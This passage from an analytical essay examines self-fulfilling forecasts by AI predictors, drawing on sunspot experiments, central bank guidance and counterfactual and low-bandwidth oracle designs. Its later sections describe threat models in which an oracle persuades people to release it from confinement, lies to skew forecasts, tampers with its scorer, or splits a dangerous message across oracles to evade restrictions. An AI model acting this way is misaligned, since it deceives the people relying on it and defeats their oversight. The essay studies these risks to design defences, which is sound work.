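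A predictor could exploit this by adding false entries to the list. Suppose the scaffold uses the exact list, and the predictor falsely claims that announcing 0.09 would make the founder's chance 0.09, and that announcing 0.11 would make it 0.11. Each claim is off by only about half a percentage point, but the list grows to five entries, three of them pessimistic, and the founder's average chance drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Even if one of the false forecasts were drawn, an auditor would need results from more than ten thousand similar startups to detect the error.

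The obvious defence is to group similar forecasts and give each group one ticket. This works well enough for a single probability, where each basin is a group. With longer forecasts, somebody has to decide which differences matter. Success has one ticket in thirteen if the scaffold treats failure in each of the next twelve months as a separate outcome, but one in two if it groups the failures together.

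### If everyone knows that the forecast is random

Game theorists argue that each person has a reason to act on a forecast drawn by lot if everyone else will, although people who learn it came from a lottery may see no reason to. In a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a random device suggests an action to each player, and each does best by following the suggestion as long as the others follow theirs.

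David Cass and Karl Shell applied similar reasoning to whole economies in 1983. They called a public signal unrelated to economic conditions a "sunspot", after William Jevons's nineteenth-century theory that real sunspots drive the business cycle. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) summarises their result as showing that any economy with several equilibria also has equilibria in which people let such a signal decide among them.

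Following a public forecast can be the better choice even for someone who knows it is random, if everyone else follows it. In the bank-run experiment in *Do Sunspots Matter* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014), groups of ten people each deposited one unit of experimental money in a bank. In one version, anyone who withdrew received 1.54 units as long as the money lasted, and whatever remained was doubled and shared among those who waited. If everyone waited, each received 2.00, and if everyone withdrew, each received 1.00. Suppose a random forecast predicts many withdrawals, and the other nine people believe it and withdraw. The tenth receives 1.00 by withdrawing and nothing by waiting. If the forecast predicts few withdrawals and the other nine wait, the tenth receives 2.00 by waiting and 1.54 by withdrawing.

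The experiment tested whether people would behave this way. Before each round, everyone saw the same forecast, which gave either a minimum or a maximum number of people who would withdraw. Participants read in the instructions that a random process generated the forecasts and that the experimenter knew no better than they did how many people would withdraw. Each group first played six practice rounds, in which Arifovic and Jiang set the number of withdrawals so that the forecasts came true. The group then played fifty rounds for money.

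The researchers varied how many people had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. They ran six groups at each of three thresholds, all with the same sequence of forecasts.

| Share who must wait for waiting to pay better | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 70 per cent | 3.30 | 8.39 |
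| 90 per cent | 8.09 | 8.78 |

People could in theory have coordinated on the forecasts at all three thresholds, but they ignored them when waiting was fairly safe or very risky and followed them when the right choice was unclear. At the 70 per cent threshold, four of the six groups switched between running and waiting when the forecast changed, throughout the session.

The scaffold should therefore take its list from how people would react, not from economic theory. At the lowest threshold, a full run is an equilibrium in theory, but only about 3 per cent of depositors withdrew after a forecast of many withdrawals. A predictor that modelled these depositors accurately would show that the forecast would not come true, so the run would never enter the lottery.

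The other two groups at 70 per cent are more worrying. They followed the forecasts at first, but in some early rounds too many people withdrew after a forecast of few withdrawals. That forecast lost its credibility, while forecasts of many withdrawals kept coming true. By about the middle of the session, people had stopped responding to the forecasts and withdrew almost every time. Two groups are limited evidence, but they suggest that a lottery held repeatedly with the same people could end in a lasting run, and that the scaffold would need to compile a new list before every draw.

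Fehr and colleagues found similar limits in a game where two players each pick a number from 0 to 100 and earn more the closer their numbers are. Without guidance, 50 is the safest pick. When both players saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100, they learned to match it almost perfectly, even though no one had trained them or told them to follow it. They coordinated less well when each also saw a private signal. Investors who hear rumours as well as the published forecast may be harder to coordinate for the same reason.

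In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) used markets with a high and a low equilibrium price. Random forecasts of a high or low price always affected trading when traders submitted offers without seeing one another's. When traders could watch offers arrive, the forecasts affected trading in only four of nine sessions, according to Fehr and colleagues. Forecasts of "sunshine" or "rain" had no effect on traders without training, presumably because they had no shared idea of what the words meant for prices. A published chance of success is clear enough to avoid that problem, but startup investors often watch what other investors do, so the forecast may not reliably affect their decisions.

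In the experiment closest to the founder's case, *Are Sunspots Learnable* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018), participants acted as firms that become more productive when other firms employ more people. Employment could settle at 6.25 or 16, with an unstable equilibrium between them at 12.54. Under the paper's formula, a firm earns 8 at the high level and 3.125 at the low one. Groups still often followed random forecasts of low employment to the less profitable level, though some settled at one level and stayed there. When the researchers paid participants for accurate forecasts instead of profits, employment stayed closer to the level that the forecast implied.

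People don't follow every random suggestion. Fehr and colleagues describe a game by Beugnot and others in which three players choose to work or strike, and working is both the most profitable and the safest choice. Random announcements of "strike" failed to coordinate the players, who drifted towards working. When Cason and Sharma tested correlated equilibrium, about 80 per cent of participants followed the recommendations. Cason and Sharma attributed the remaining cases to doubts about whether the other player would follow. Duffy and Feltovich found that people learned to ignore recommendations that served them badly.

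On balance, the lottery can still work when people know about it. A forecast from the founder's list also has an advantage over the laboratory forecasts, which carried no information beyond what people read into them. If the list is accurate, nine in ten startups succeed when the lottery draws 0.9, so investors have a track record to rely on.

But the founder's good outcome is as fragile as it was when the list leaked. If more than roughly 1 per cent of the reaction follows the lottery's average of 0.5 instead of the forecast drawn, 0.8 and 0.9 both stop being self-consistent. The what-if-announced queries should therefore describe the lottery as well as the number, and the laboratory results suggest that the answers will depend on how unsure people are about one another.

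### When the list contains a catastrophe

A lottery gives every forecast on the list some chance of being drawn, including one that no reasonable person would choose. If each list includes a catastrophic forecast with a weight of one in a hundred, the chance of drawing at least one catastrophe over a hundred independent questions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though the risk in a single draw may look acceptable.

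Whether the lottery is still safer than letting the predictor choose depends on how much people trust the predictor. Suppose a list has n equally weighted entries, one of them catastrophic, and the predictor would choose that one with probability p if allowed. The lottery reduces the risk only if p is greater than 1/n. With two entries, the predictor would have to choose the catastrophe more than half the time for the lottery to help, but with a thousand entries, more than one time in a thousand would be enough. A lottery therefore makes most sense for someone who suspects the predictor of malice and has a long list with few disasters on it.

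People may accept a small risk of this kind. *On sunspots, bank runs, and Glass–Steagall* (Shell and Zhang, 2019) presents a model in which two depositors tolerate the possibility of a panic as long as its probability is small. The model includes the initial decision to deposit, which suggests that a lottery can also change behaviour before the draw. If investors know that the founder has an even chance of receiving a forecast of 0.1, some may decide not to meet her.

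A natural reply to the objection is to let people strike out unacceptable forecasts before the draw. They could also use a written standard to decide which to strike out, such as the limit on predicted harm in the framework from Bengio's team. If a trustee strikes out 0.1, an equal draw between the other two gives the founder an average chance of 0.85. If the trustee also strikes out 0.8, only 0.9 is left, so the trustee has in effect chosen the forecast.

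Each strike therefore gives part of the choice back to people and brings back the problems of showing anyone the list. People with opposed interests may also strike out every forecast. If the founder's trustee removes 0.1 and her rival removes 0.8 and 0.9, the scaffold has nothing to publish, and the founder's chance of success stays at the baseline of 0.4. The rules could allow each side only one strike, but if the trustee removed 0.1 and the rival removed 0.9, the only forecast left would be 0.8, the least stable of the three.

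Letting the trustee strike out forecasts also makes the draw depend on how the predictor describes each outcome. Suppose the predictor falsely reports that success would lead the company to release a dangerous product. The trustee strikes out 0.8 and 0.9, the scaffold publishes 0.1, and the company probably fails without anyone discovering the lie.

The draw limits what a predictor can gain by hiding harm. If people choose freely, a catastrophe that the predictor disguises as the best option is certain to happen. If they only strike out forecasts that look unacceptable, and ten equally weighted forecasts remain, the disguised catastrophe has a one in ten chance of being drawn. The draw doesn't make it harder for a predictor to exclude a good outcome, because one convincing lie is enough to make people strike it out.

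### What the founder gives up

Every forecast the lottery can produce is correct, but drawing one by lot lowers the founder's average chance of success. A trustee with the full list of forecasts would have given her a 0.9 chance. An equal draw between the two stable forecasts lowers that by 40 percentage points on average, to 0.5, and a draw from a random starting probability lowers it by 64, to 0.26. She would do better with no forecast at all than with the second draw, because her baseline chance is 0.4.

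The same loss can be calculated for the bank experiment. The random sequence predicted many withdrawals in 28 of the 50 paid rounds. A group that followed every forecast perfectly would have earned an average of 1.44 units per person per round, while a group that always waited would have earned 2.00.

The loss from drawing a forecast at random grows with the number of parts in the question. If the fund with ten independent startups drew one of its 1,024 stable combinations at random, its committee would not have to read them all. But only about five of the ten companies would succeed on average, compared with nine under the most favourable combination. The committee could do much better by giving the scaffold a single instruction to prefer combinations in which more companies succeed.

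A lottery is easier to defend when the people affected want opposite things and none has a better claim than the others. If two equally deserving companies are competing for one market, and whichever one the forecast favours will win, an even draw is fair because neither company gives up anything it was entitled to.

Drawing by lot can also help when reading the list would spoil the forecasts, because the scaffold can draw one without showing anyone the list. The smoker who wants to know her chance of quitting would see only the number drawn. Suppose her two self-consistent forecasts are 0.2 and 0.6. An even draw gives her an average chance of 0.4, while a doctor who read the list for her would have chosen 0.6.

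## People name the forecast first and the predictor checks it

The founder could avoid both the list and the lottery by first saying which forecast she would like to come true. She commits to a number, and the scaffold uses a single query to ask the predictor what the outcome would be if that number were announced. If the estimate is within, say, half a percentage point of her number, the scaffold publishes her number. Otherwise it publishes nothing, and she may propose another.

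If she proposes 0.9, the predictor confirms it. If she proposes 0.5, the predictor estimates 0.417, so the scaffold rejects the forecast. It also rejects a forecast of certain success, because publishing it would give her only a 0.95 chance.

This design lets the founder act for herself. She couldn't do that with the full list, because reading it would have changed her chances. If she proposes 0.9 and gets a "yes", she isn't shown that 0.1 would also have held, though she may suspect it. The predictor can still block a proposal by falsely answering "no", but it can't propose its own forecast if the scaffold tells her only yes or no.

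The check doesn't settle who may propose. If her rival asks first and proposes 0.1, the predictor confirms that as well.

### When people adopt the predictor's answer

A scaffold that only rejects proposals is frustrating to use, so a designer may prefer to show the founder the predictor's estimate. She proposes 0.5, sees 0.417, and takes it for a better forecast, although 0.417 wouldn't hold either. If she keeps replacing her proposal with each new estimate, where she ends up depends on which basin her first proposal was in.

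| First proposal | First answer | After ten revisions | Where the revisions lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.674 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The second row is the most misleading. A founder who proposes 0.7 has asked for too little, since 0.9 would have held, but when she sees 0.674 she will probably conclude that she asked for slightly too much. Each downward revision seems small and realistic, but together they remove most of her chance of success.

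*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who run into this problem without proposing a forecast. They keep asking a predictor the same question, get a different answer each time, and try to work out what is going wrong. Eventually the answers settle on a fixed point that nobody chose. The essay adds that two predictors could lead each other to a fixed point in the same way if each learned the other's forecast, even if neither had a model of itself.

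Heitzig is less concerned about where such a sequence ends if it starts from the baseline. One version of his rule reports the range from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated querying reaches from there, under certain conditions that his startup example doesn't fully meet. He argues that the rule can leave out the other fixed points because someone who honestly starts from the baseline won't reach them. But a founder who starts from what she hopes for is no less honest, because the scaffold publishes nothing until the predictor has checked it.

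If g never falls as the forecast rises, she can benefit from the drift by proposing a forecast of 1 first. The predictor's answers then fall from 0.95 to 0.933 and 0.923, and the ninth is within half a percentage point of 0.9. They can't fall below 0.9, because any forecast above 0.9 gives a probability of at least g(0.9), which is 0.9. Revising down from 1 therefore always leads to the highest self-consistent forecast, and revising up from 0 leads to the lowest. This doesn't work if people react against forecasts, because the answers can then overshoot a self-consistent forecast.

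### Few queries, but only for forecasts that someone imagines

Checking one proposed forecast takes one query, while listing every self-fulfilling forecast for a single yes-or-no question takes at least 101. The difference is much larger for the fund with ten startups. It can propose 0.9 for all ten and have the predictor check that combination, without searching through the other 59,048 self-fulfilling combinations.

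The fund can do this only because it already knows what to propose. If it guessed blindly about one startup, in whole percentage points and with a tolerance of half a point, it would have about a 15 per cent chance of passing, because 15 of the 101 possible forecasts pass. Blind guesses about all ten startups would have roughly a one in 190 million chance of all passing. A forecast several pages long makes many more than ten claims, and people who write down the future they want will almost always get some of them wrong. They will then have to revise the text, and if they let the predictor's answers guide the revisions, the drift returns.

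People also can't propose an outcome that hasn't occurred to them. Suppose a struggling town asks whether a forecast that its factory will reopen would hold, and the answer is no. A forecast that the town would become a centre for repairing wind turbines might have held, and a complete list would then have included it, but nobody asked about it. Checking proposals therefore suits people who know what they want and need to find out whether announcing it would make it happen.

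### Forecasting and committing

Central banks are the best-documented case of institutions that announce forecasts they want to come true, and their audience knows what they want. Long-term borrowing costs depend on where people expect short-term interest rates to go, so a central bank can change those costs today by convincing people of where short-term rates are headed. Economists call such announcements forward guidance.

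In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until at least late 2014. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) pointed out that this could be a forecast that the economy would stay weak and the committee would respond in its usual way, or a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner. They call the forecast Delphic guidance, after the oracle, and the promise Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast.

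The promise is useful when interest rates are at zero and the bank can't cut them further. Committing to an unusually generous policy later encourages people to spend now. But once the recovery arrives, that spending has already happened, and the bank will be tempted to raise rates to control inflation. If the public foresees this, the promise has no effect, and the bank has only its reputation to make the promise credible. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper, proposed that the committee commit to start raising rates once unemployment fell below 7 per cent or expected inflation rose above 3 per cent.

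The public may also hear a forecast when the bank means to announce a choice. Campbell and colleagues studied how professional forecasters responded from 1994 to 2007 when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly signalled higher rates. Higher rates should slow the economy, but the forecasters lowered their forecasts of unemployment and raised their forecasts of inflation. They apparently inferred that the Federal Reserve knew something good about the economy. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, a follow-up by Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), attributed these responses entirely to Delphic guidance. The paper left open whether the Federal Reserve had also succeeded in making promises.

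What-if-announced queries prevent the predictor from making this inference, but the founder's investors could still make it. A forecast of 0.9 may persuade them more if they think it reflects private knowledge than if they know she proposed the number herself. The query therefore has to specify what they will know about where the number came from.

### A path that nobody believed

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, has published forecasts of its own interest rate since 2007. In *Forward Guidance*, Svensson (2015) judges such a forecast by comparing it with the rates that financial markets expect just before and just after publication. If the forecast is credible, market expectations move towards it.

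In September 2011 the Riksbank forecast that its policy rate would rise by about 0.75 percentage points over the next six quarters. Markets expected a fall of about 0.75 points before the announcement, and they still expected a fall afterwards. The Riksbank then cut the rate by a full point, so its forecast was wrong by about 1.75 points. A predictor that accurately modeled the markets and the bank's board should have rejected the forecast if anyone had used it to check the forecast before the announcement.

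Svensson had a stake in this argument, because he sat on the board and consistently voted against its policy. To restrain borrowing, the board kept interest rates higher than inflation and unemployment seemed to require, a policy known as "leaning against the wind". He thought the markets' disbelief did Sweden some good, because it lowered borrowing costs when the economy was weak. If whoever proposes a forecast chooses badly, people can protect themselves by refusing to believe it.

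Svensson's account of New Zealand includes a case that resembles the founder's revisions. Markets expected much lower interest rates than the central bank had announced, and the bank lowered its next forecast to roughly what the markets already expected. Svensson thinks the markets were ahead of the bank. But if a bank always revised its forecast this way, the markets' first reaction would determine its policy.

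The Riksbank now describes its policy rate forecast as "an assessment" and "not a promise" in *What is the policy rate forecast?*. Its *Account of Monetary Policy 2025* (2026) reports that the bank cut its rate more than it had forecast in 2025, while its forecasting errors in general were in line with those of other forecasters. The bank could have made the rate forecast exact by stopping the cuts earlier, but output was lower and unemployment higher than it had expected, and responding to the economy was more important than matching the forecast.

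### The announcement of 2012

The European Central Bank (ECB) had more success with a promise to act. In 2012 Italy and Spain were paying far more to borrow than Germany. One explanation was that fear of default can be self-fulfilling. If investors expect a government to default, they charge it more or refuse to lend, which makes default more likely. If they expect repayment, the government can borrow cheaply and repay.

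In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. That September, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012) set out a programme for buying government bonds with no limit fixed in advance. Draghi said that large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium", in which expectations fed on themselves, and that the bank would intervene to break those expectations. He also blamed governments' policy mistakes for the bad equilibrium, so the ECB would buy only the bonds of countries that carried out agreed reforms.

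*The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014) estimated the effect from bond prices around three announcements between July and September, allowing for 151 kinds of economic news that might have moved prices on the same days. Italian and Spanish interest rates fell by about two percentage points on two-year bonds and about one point on ten-year bonds, while German and French rates hardly changed. The fall showed no sign of reversing within five days. Almost two years later, no country had asked to use the programme.

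Economists disagree about whether Europe had two possible self-fulfilling expectations, although the central bank's announcement appears to have moved it from one to the other. Bocola and Dovis (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, looked for evidence in how long Italy borrowed for. A government that fears a sudden refusal to lend should borrow for longer periods, so that less debt falls due at once. In their model, a government in trouble because of a weak economy should borrow for shorter periods, which gets it a better rate. Italy shifted to shorter-term debt, which fits the second case. In the model, self-fulfilling fear accounts for only 13 per cent, on average, of Italy's extra borrowing cost in 2008–2012.

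Italian borrowing costs also fell by more after the announcement than removing this fear alone would explain. Bocola and Dovis take this as evidence that investors had come to expect bailouts. If so, the announcement worked by changing who would bear the losses, and it may have encouraged governments to borrow too much.

Their estimate covers one kind of self-fulfilling crisis, in which lenders suddenly refuse to refinance a government. It doesn't cover a slower kind, in which high interest rates add to the debt until default becomes likely. Other models give panic a larger role. *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises, Revisited*, by Aguiar, Chatterjee and Cole, reports that allowing for a wider range of self-fulfilling crises makes default five times as likely. This result comes from a model economy, so it shows that such crises could matter a great deal but not that they did in Italy in 2012.

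### What a bare forecast lacks

The ECB could create the money to buy the bonds, and the Riksbank sets the interest rate it forecasts, but a predictor that confirms the founder's forecast of 0.9 can do nothing to make it come true. Whether it does depends entirely on whether people believe it.

The startup example can show how much this matters. Suppose that a wealthy backer credibly promises to rescue 15 per cent of the startups that would otherwise fail, whatever the forecast. The chance of success after a forecast of q is then

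g(q) + 0.15 × (1 − g(q)).

The promise changes the reaction function, so the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.8 disappear and the only self-consistent forecast left is about 0.94. Once that forecast is public, the backer has to rescue only about one startup in ninety, compared with more than one in eight after a forecast of 0.1. A strong enough promise reduces how often the backer has to act on it, which may be why the ECB's programme could work without buying anything.

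Suppose some investors distrust the forecast, so 5 per cent of the reaction stays where it would be without an announcement. With the backer's promise, there is still only one self-consistent forecast, about 0.88. Without the promise, the only forecast the predictor could truthfully confirm is about 0.13.

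## Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

Every design so far looks for forecasts that stay correct after people read them, and when there are several, somebody or something has to choose one. Asking for the baseline, the chance of success if nobody reads the forecast, avoids that choice. For the founder, the baseline is 0.4, and an honest predictor can give no other answer. But reading the forecast may change her chance of success, so 0.4 may no longer be correct once she has seen it.

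### Scoring only the answers that nobody sees

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would trick or persuade people into releasing it from confinement. The oracle will give that answer if release brings the highest reward. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove this motive, but would also remove any reason to be accurate. The paper's "counterfactual oracle" is therefore rewarded only on a small random share of questions, whose answers nobody reads.

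1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as whether a startup will still be trading in two years.
2. The oracle gives its answer.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, with a small probability such as 1 in 100.
4. If the device spares the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read it.
5. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

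Let e be the probability of erasure and b the baseline. Under squared error, the expected penalty for answering q to a yes-or-no question is

e × [(q − b)² + b(1 − b)].

The second term in this formula is constant because the forecast can't affect b. If people read the forecasts that earn the score, g(q) replaces b, and a predictor can gain by making the event more predictable. With e at 0.01, the founder's oracle expects a penalty of 0.0024 for answering 0.4, 0.0033 for 0.1 and 0.0049 for 0.9. Its expected penalty is lowest when it reports the baseline of 0.4, so it gains nothing by pushing her towards failure or success.

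Two papers from 2019 use causal diagrams to make the argument. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, the oracle has a "read mode", where the reward is always zero, and a "reward mode", where nobody reads the answer. The answer can't affect the reward through people's behaviour in either mode. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* combines the two modes in one diagram by adding a twin of the world in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the twin, so changing the actual world can't raise it.

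The design doesn't need a reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) applies it to a system that only continues a series of observations. When the device erases a prediction, the system receives a special message, and its task is always to predict the next observation as though that message had just arrived. Armstrong adds that the result is easier to interpret than a self-consistent forecast because its definition isn't circular, as it is simply what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction.

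The argument works only if the oracle tries to maximize its score on each answer separately. An oracle that maximized its total score could use published forecasts to make later unread questions easier. For example, if gloomy forecasts discouraged investors so much that the baseline for later founders fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the unavoidable part of the oracle's penalty on each erased answer would fall from 0.24 to 0.09. The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the automatic scorer or foresee the draw. If it could foresee that people would read an answer, its score for that answer would be zero whatever it said.

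### Four designs on the same problem

In 2019, Armstrong compared this oracle with three others on an invented problem. Each oracle predicts a number x between −5 and 5, and the prediction affects the number later observed. On average, that number is 2x + 2 for predictions up to −1, x + 1 for predictions between −1 and 1, and −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for predictions above 1. Only −2 and 4 are self-consistent, meaning that the average observation equals the prediction. Repeated forecasting returns to 4 from nearby values but moves away from −2.

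The noise also depends on the prediction. Its standard deviation is 0 for predictions up to −2.5, then 1 for predictions up to 1, and equal to the prediction itself above that. Announcing 4 is right on average, but its expected squared error, or loss, is 4² = 16. Announcing −2 has a loss of 1. Announcing −2.5 always leads to an observation of −3, so the prediction is false, but its loss is only 0.25 because there is no noise. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent cheating, such as hacking the scorer or tricking the people involved.

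| Design | Prediction it settles on | Average observation if people read it | Expected squared error if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 in 69.3 per cent of runs | 4 | 16 |
| Ignores its own influence | −5 in 30.7 per cent of runs | −8 | 9 |
| Chooses among 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3 per cent of runs | −2 | 1 |
| Chooses among 11 whole numbers | −3 in 49.7 per cent of runs | −4 | 1 |
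| Chooses among 101 values | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Predicts as if erased | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first design starts with a random guess and then predicts the average of everything it has observed. Of the possible starting points, 30% lie below −2, where each prediction causes a lower observation, and about the same share of runs fall to the limit of −5. The design's loss is higher after it settles than while it is learning.

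The next two designs try each permitted value repeatedly and keep the one with the lowest average loss. With 101 permitted values, the oracle first finds the honest-looking −2.5, then switches from it to the cheat at 2.5. If only whole numbers are permitted, it can't choose either value.

On every turn, the counterfactual oracle's prediction had a one in ten chance of being erased, which set the published number to zero. Observations on those turns average 1, so the oracle learns to predict 1, and it can't gain by cheating because nobody receives its answer. But the prediction is wrong whenever people do read it, because the observation averages 2 after they see 1. Its loss is 2, double that of the self-consistent prediction of −2, although no preference among outcomes influenced it.

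### When people fix the permitted answers

The design with 11 whole numbers is an example of Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle. People list the answers they consider safe, and the oracle can give only one of those. The strictest version allows only yes or no. For longer answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest message that might persuade someone to release the oracle, and permit only messages shorter than that.

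This oracle earns its reward on answers that people read. If it has to name the company whose shares will do best next week, for instance, it could receive

(n − r)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank that the named company goes on to reach. First place earns 1 and last place earns 0. The oracle then has a reason to name a company whose shares will rise because it named them.

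A short list makes a dangerous message unlikely, but the oracle still chooses from the list. In the numerical example, people set the list of 11 numbers, but the oracle's score ruled out the number 4 and left the choice between −2 and −3 to chance. If the number were a town's budget surplus, residents would much prefer 4. Likewise, if the founder's list contained only 0.1 and 0.9, the predictor's choice between them would be enough to decide whether her company survives.

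Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this limit and recommend the design for questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer on the list is the same whether or not anyone sees the oracle's answer. The founder's question fails this condition because 0.1 would score better than 0.9 if nobody saw the answer, being closer to her 0.4 chance, but the two would score equally well if people saw it, since either would come true. According to the paper, the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

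Splitting a long answer among several oracles can also defeat the restriction. If people trust messages of up to five bits, each oracle can choose among 32 answers, and two oracles together can specify one of 1,024. But two harmless halves may form a dangerous message. The paper therefore requires people to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. They can't do this if the halves make sense only together.

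### A forecast of a world that no longer exists

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that this premise is false from the moment people consult the oracle, because they intend to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes a situation they won't be in.

In the startup example, the oracle reports 0.4. If investors treat this as an ordinary forecast, the founder's chance of success becomes g(0.4), or about 0.31. The answer is nine percentage points too high because reading it lowered her chance by that amount. Founders whose answers the device erases succeed 40 per cent of the time, so they do better than founders who receive their answers. The founder also can't learn her real options from the 0.4, since it differs from every outcome that a self-consistent announcement would bring: 0.1,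 0.8 and 0.9.

A defender can reply that 0.4, if clearly labelled, is a true statement about what would have happened if nobody had read it, not a forecast of what will happen now. Investors who understand the label may also react differently, since g describes their reaction to an ordinary forecast. If they already expected roughly 0.4, they might barely react. But a newspaper would probably print "40 per cent chance of success" and leave out the condition.

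Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies' baseline profits, which they made when nobody read the forecast, ranged from 0 to 25. When people did read it, a company made 70 per cent of its baseline profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company with a baseline profit of 6 made 7.8 after the network predicted 6.

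This example also shows that the design can give up accuracy for little benefit. Each company has only one self-consistent forecast, 1.75 times its baseline, so an honest predictor would have had no discretion. For the company with a baseline of 6, it would have announced 10.5 and been right. Every company's profit is 30 per cent above its published forecast, so the counterfactual forecasts are still good enough for an investor who only wants to know which company will earn most.

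Readers' error is the distance between the published baseline b and g(b), the probability once b is published. For tomorrow's rain it is zero. If the reaction function is 0.7 + 0.25(q − 0.7), publishing a baseline of 0.66 leads to a probability of 0.69, which is close enough for most purposes. A scaffold could measure the distance with a single what-if-announced query and withhold the baseline when the distance is large. Armstrong similarly proposes comparing the oracle's predictions with and without the assumption of erasure to estimate how far an answer could manipulate events. This query is easier to check than most because the scaffold regularly publishes baselines and can record what happens afterward.

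Even an accurate baseline can leave the founder badly off. If her baseline were 0.12 instead of 0.4, announcing it would give her a chance of 0.11, an error of only one percentage point. The oracle would pass the check, and she would never learn that an announcement of 0.9 would also have come true.

For warnings, however, the baseline may be what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. An oracle might report that a flood would drown two hundred people if nobody read its answer. The town could then evacuate and prevent those deaths. A self-consistent forecast would have to account for the evacuation and might report almost no deaths, which would give people little reason to leave.

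### Forecasters that learn from one another

Erasing one answer doesn't help if people replace it with another. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict that people will ask a second one, and its answer would then describe what happens after they read the second oracle's answer.

Separate organisations can break this rule without intending to. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle for startup investors, and each independently erases one answer in a hundred at random. When one firm erases its forecast, investors still read the other firm's 99 times out of 100. Each oracle is therefore trained to predict what happens after investors read the other's forecast. If both start at 0.4, their forecasts will fall to about 0.31 and keep falling until they settle just above 0.1. Neither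 oracle is ever rewarded for influencing anyone, but their forecasts change in the same way as those of an analyst who keeps correcting a forecast for people's reactions.

Both firms can solve this by using the same random draw, so that they erase their answers to the same questions. If they drew separately, they could learn only from questions where both answers happened to be erased, which would be one in ten thousand. With three firms it would be one in a million. A shared draw is technically simple, but competitors would have to agree to it, and a newcomer that refused would contaminate everyone else's training. Human analysts cause the same problem if investors turn to them whenever the oracle's answer is erased.

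### What a capable model could work out

A highly capable model could infer from economics textbooks or first principles that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, even if it never saw one in training. It could then use this knowledge once people were reading its answers.

Random erasure offers a better defence than training on old records alone. A model trained on history might detect that a new question is about the future and answer it differently. With random erasure, the device decides whether to erase an answer only after the model has given it, so the model can't predict which answers will be scored. If it announces 0 to make startups fail predictably, it gives the same answer on erased questions, where 40 per cent of startups succeed. Its expected squared error there is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the honest answer, so training discourages this strategy, and information about self-fulfilling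 forecasts doesn't help the model score better.

A model that already had a stake in the outcome might accept the lower score. If one answer in a hundred is erased, forecasting 0.1 instead of 0.4 lowers its score by an average of only 0.0009 per question, and people read the other 99 answers. But about a dozen erased cases would usually be enough for people to detect that 0.1 was too low. If forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both have come true, however, no one could tell from the outcomes that a predictor had favoured 0.1.

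*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a more direct test. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model leans towards simple experiments, it may be choosing predictions that are easy to fulfil. The researchers would then repeat the test, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer.

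The defence depends on erasing enough answers. To estimate the baseline for startups like the founder's with a standard error of five percentage points, the oracle needs about 96 erased cases. That takes about 9,600 startups if one answer in a hundred is erased, or 960 if one in ten is. An answer can be scored only once the outcome is known, so learning to forecast ten years ahead takes at least ten years. When people read an answer, the developer should skip the learning step rather than record a reward of zero. Zero is a perfect score under squared error, so a crude learning method might reinforce whatever answer the oracle had just given.

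Frequent erasure leaves people without many of the forecasts they asked for. The town would get no warning of some floods, and somebody would have to carry out a medical treatment even though nobody had read the forecast of whether it works. Developers can erase fewer forecasts by training the oracle first on records from before it existed, when nobody could have read its answers, and then erasing new forecasts only to keep it up to date.

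*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasures into the model that the oracle uses for planning. The oracle works out which answer would score best in an imagined world where nobody reads it. In the real world, people receive every answer, so the town no longer misses warnings. But the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the model represents a world without the oracle, and that becomes harder to check the longer people have relied on the oracle.

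### Counterfactual questions without erasure

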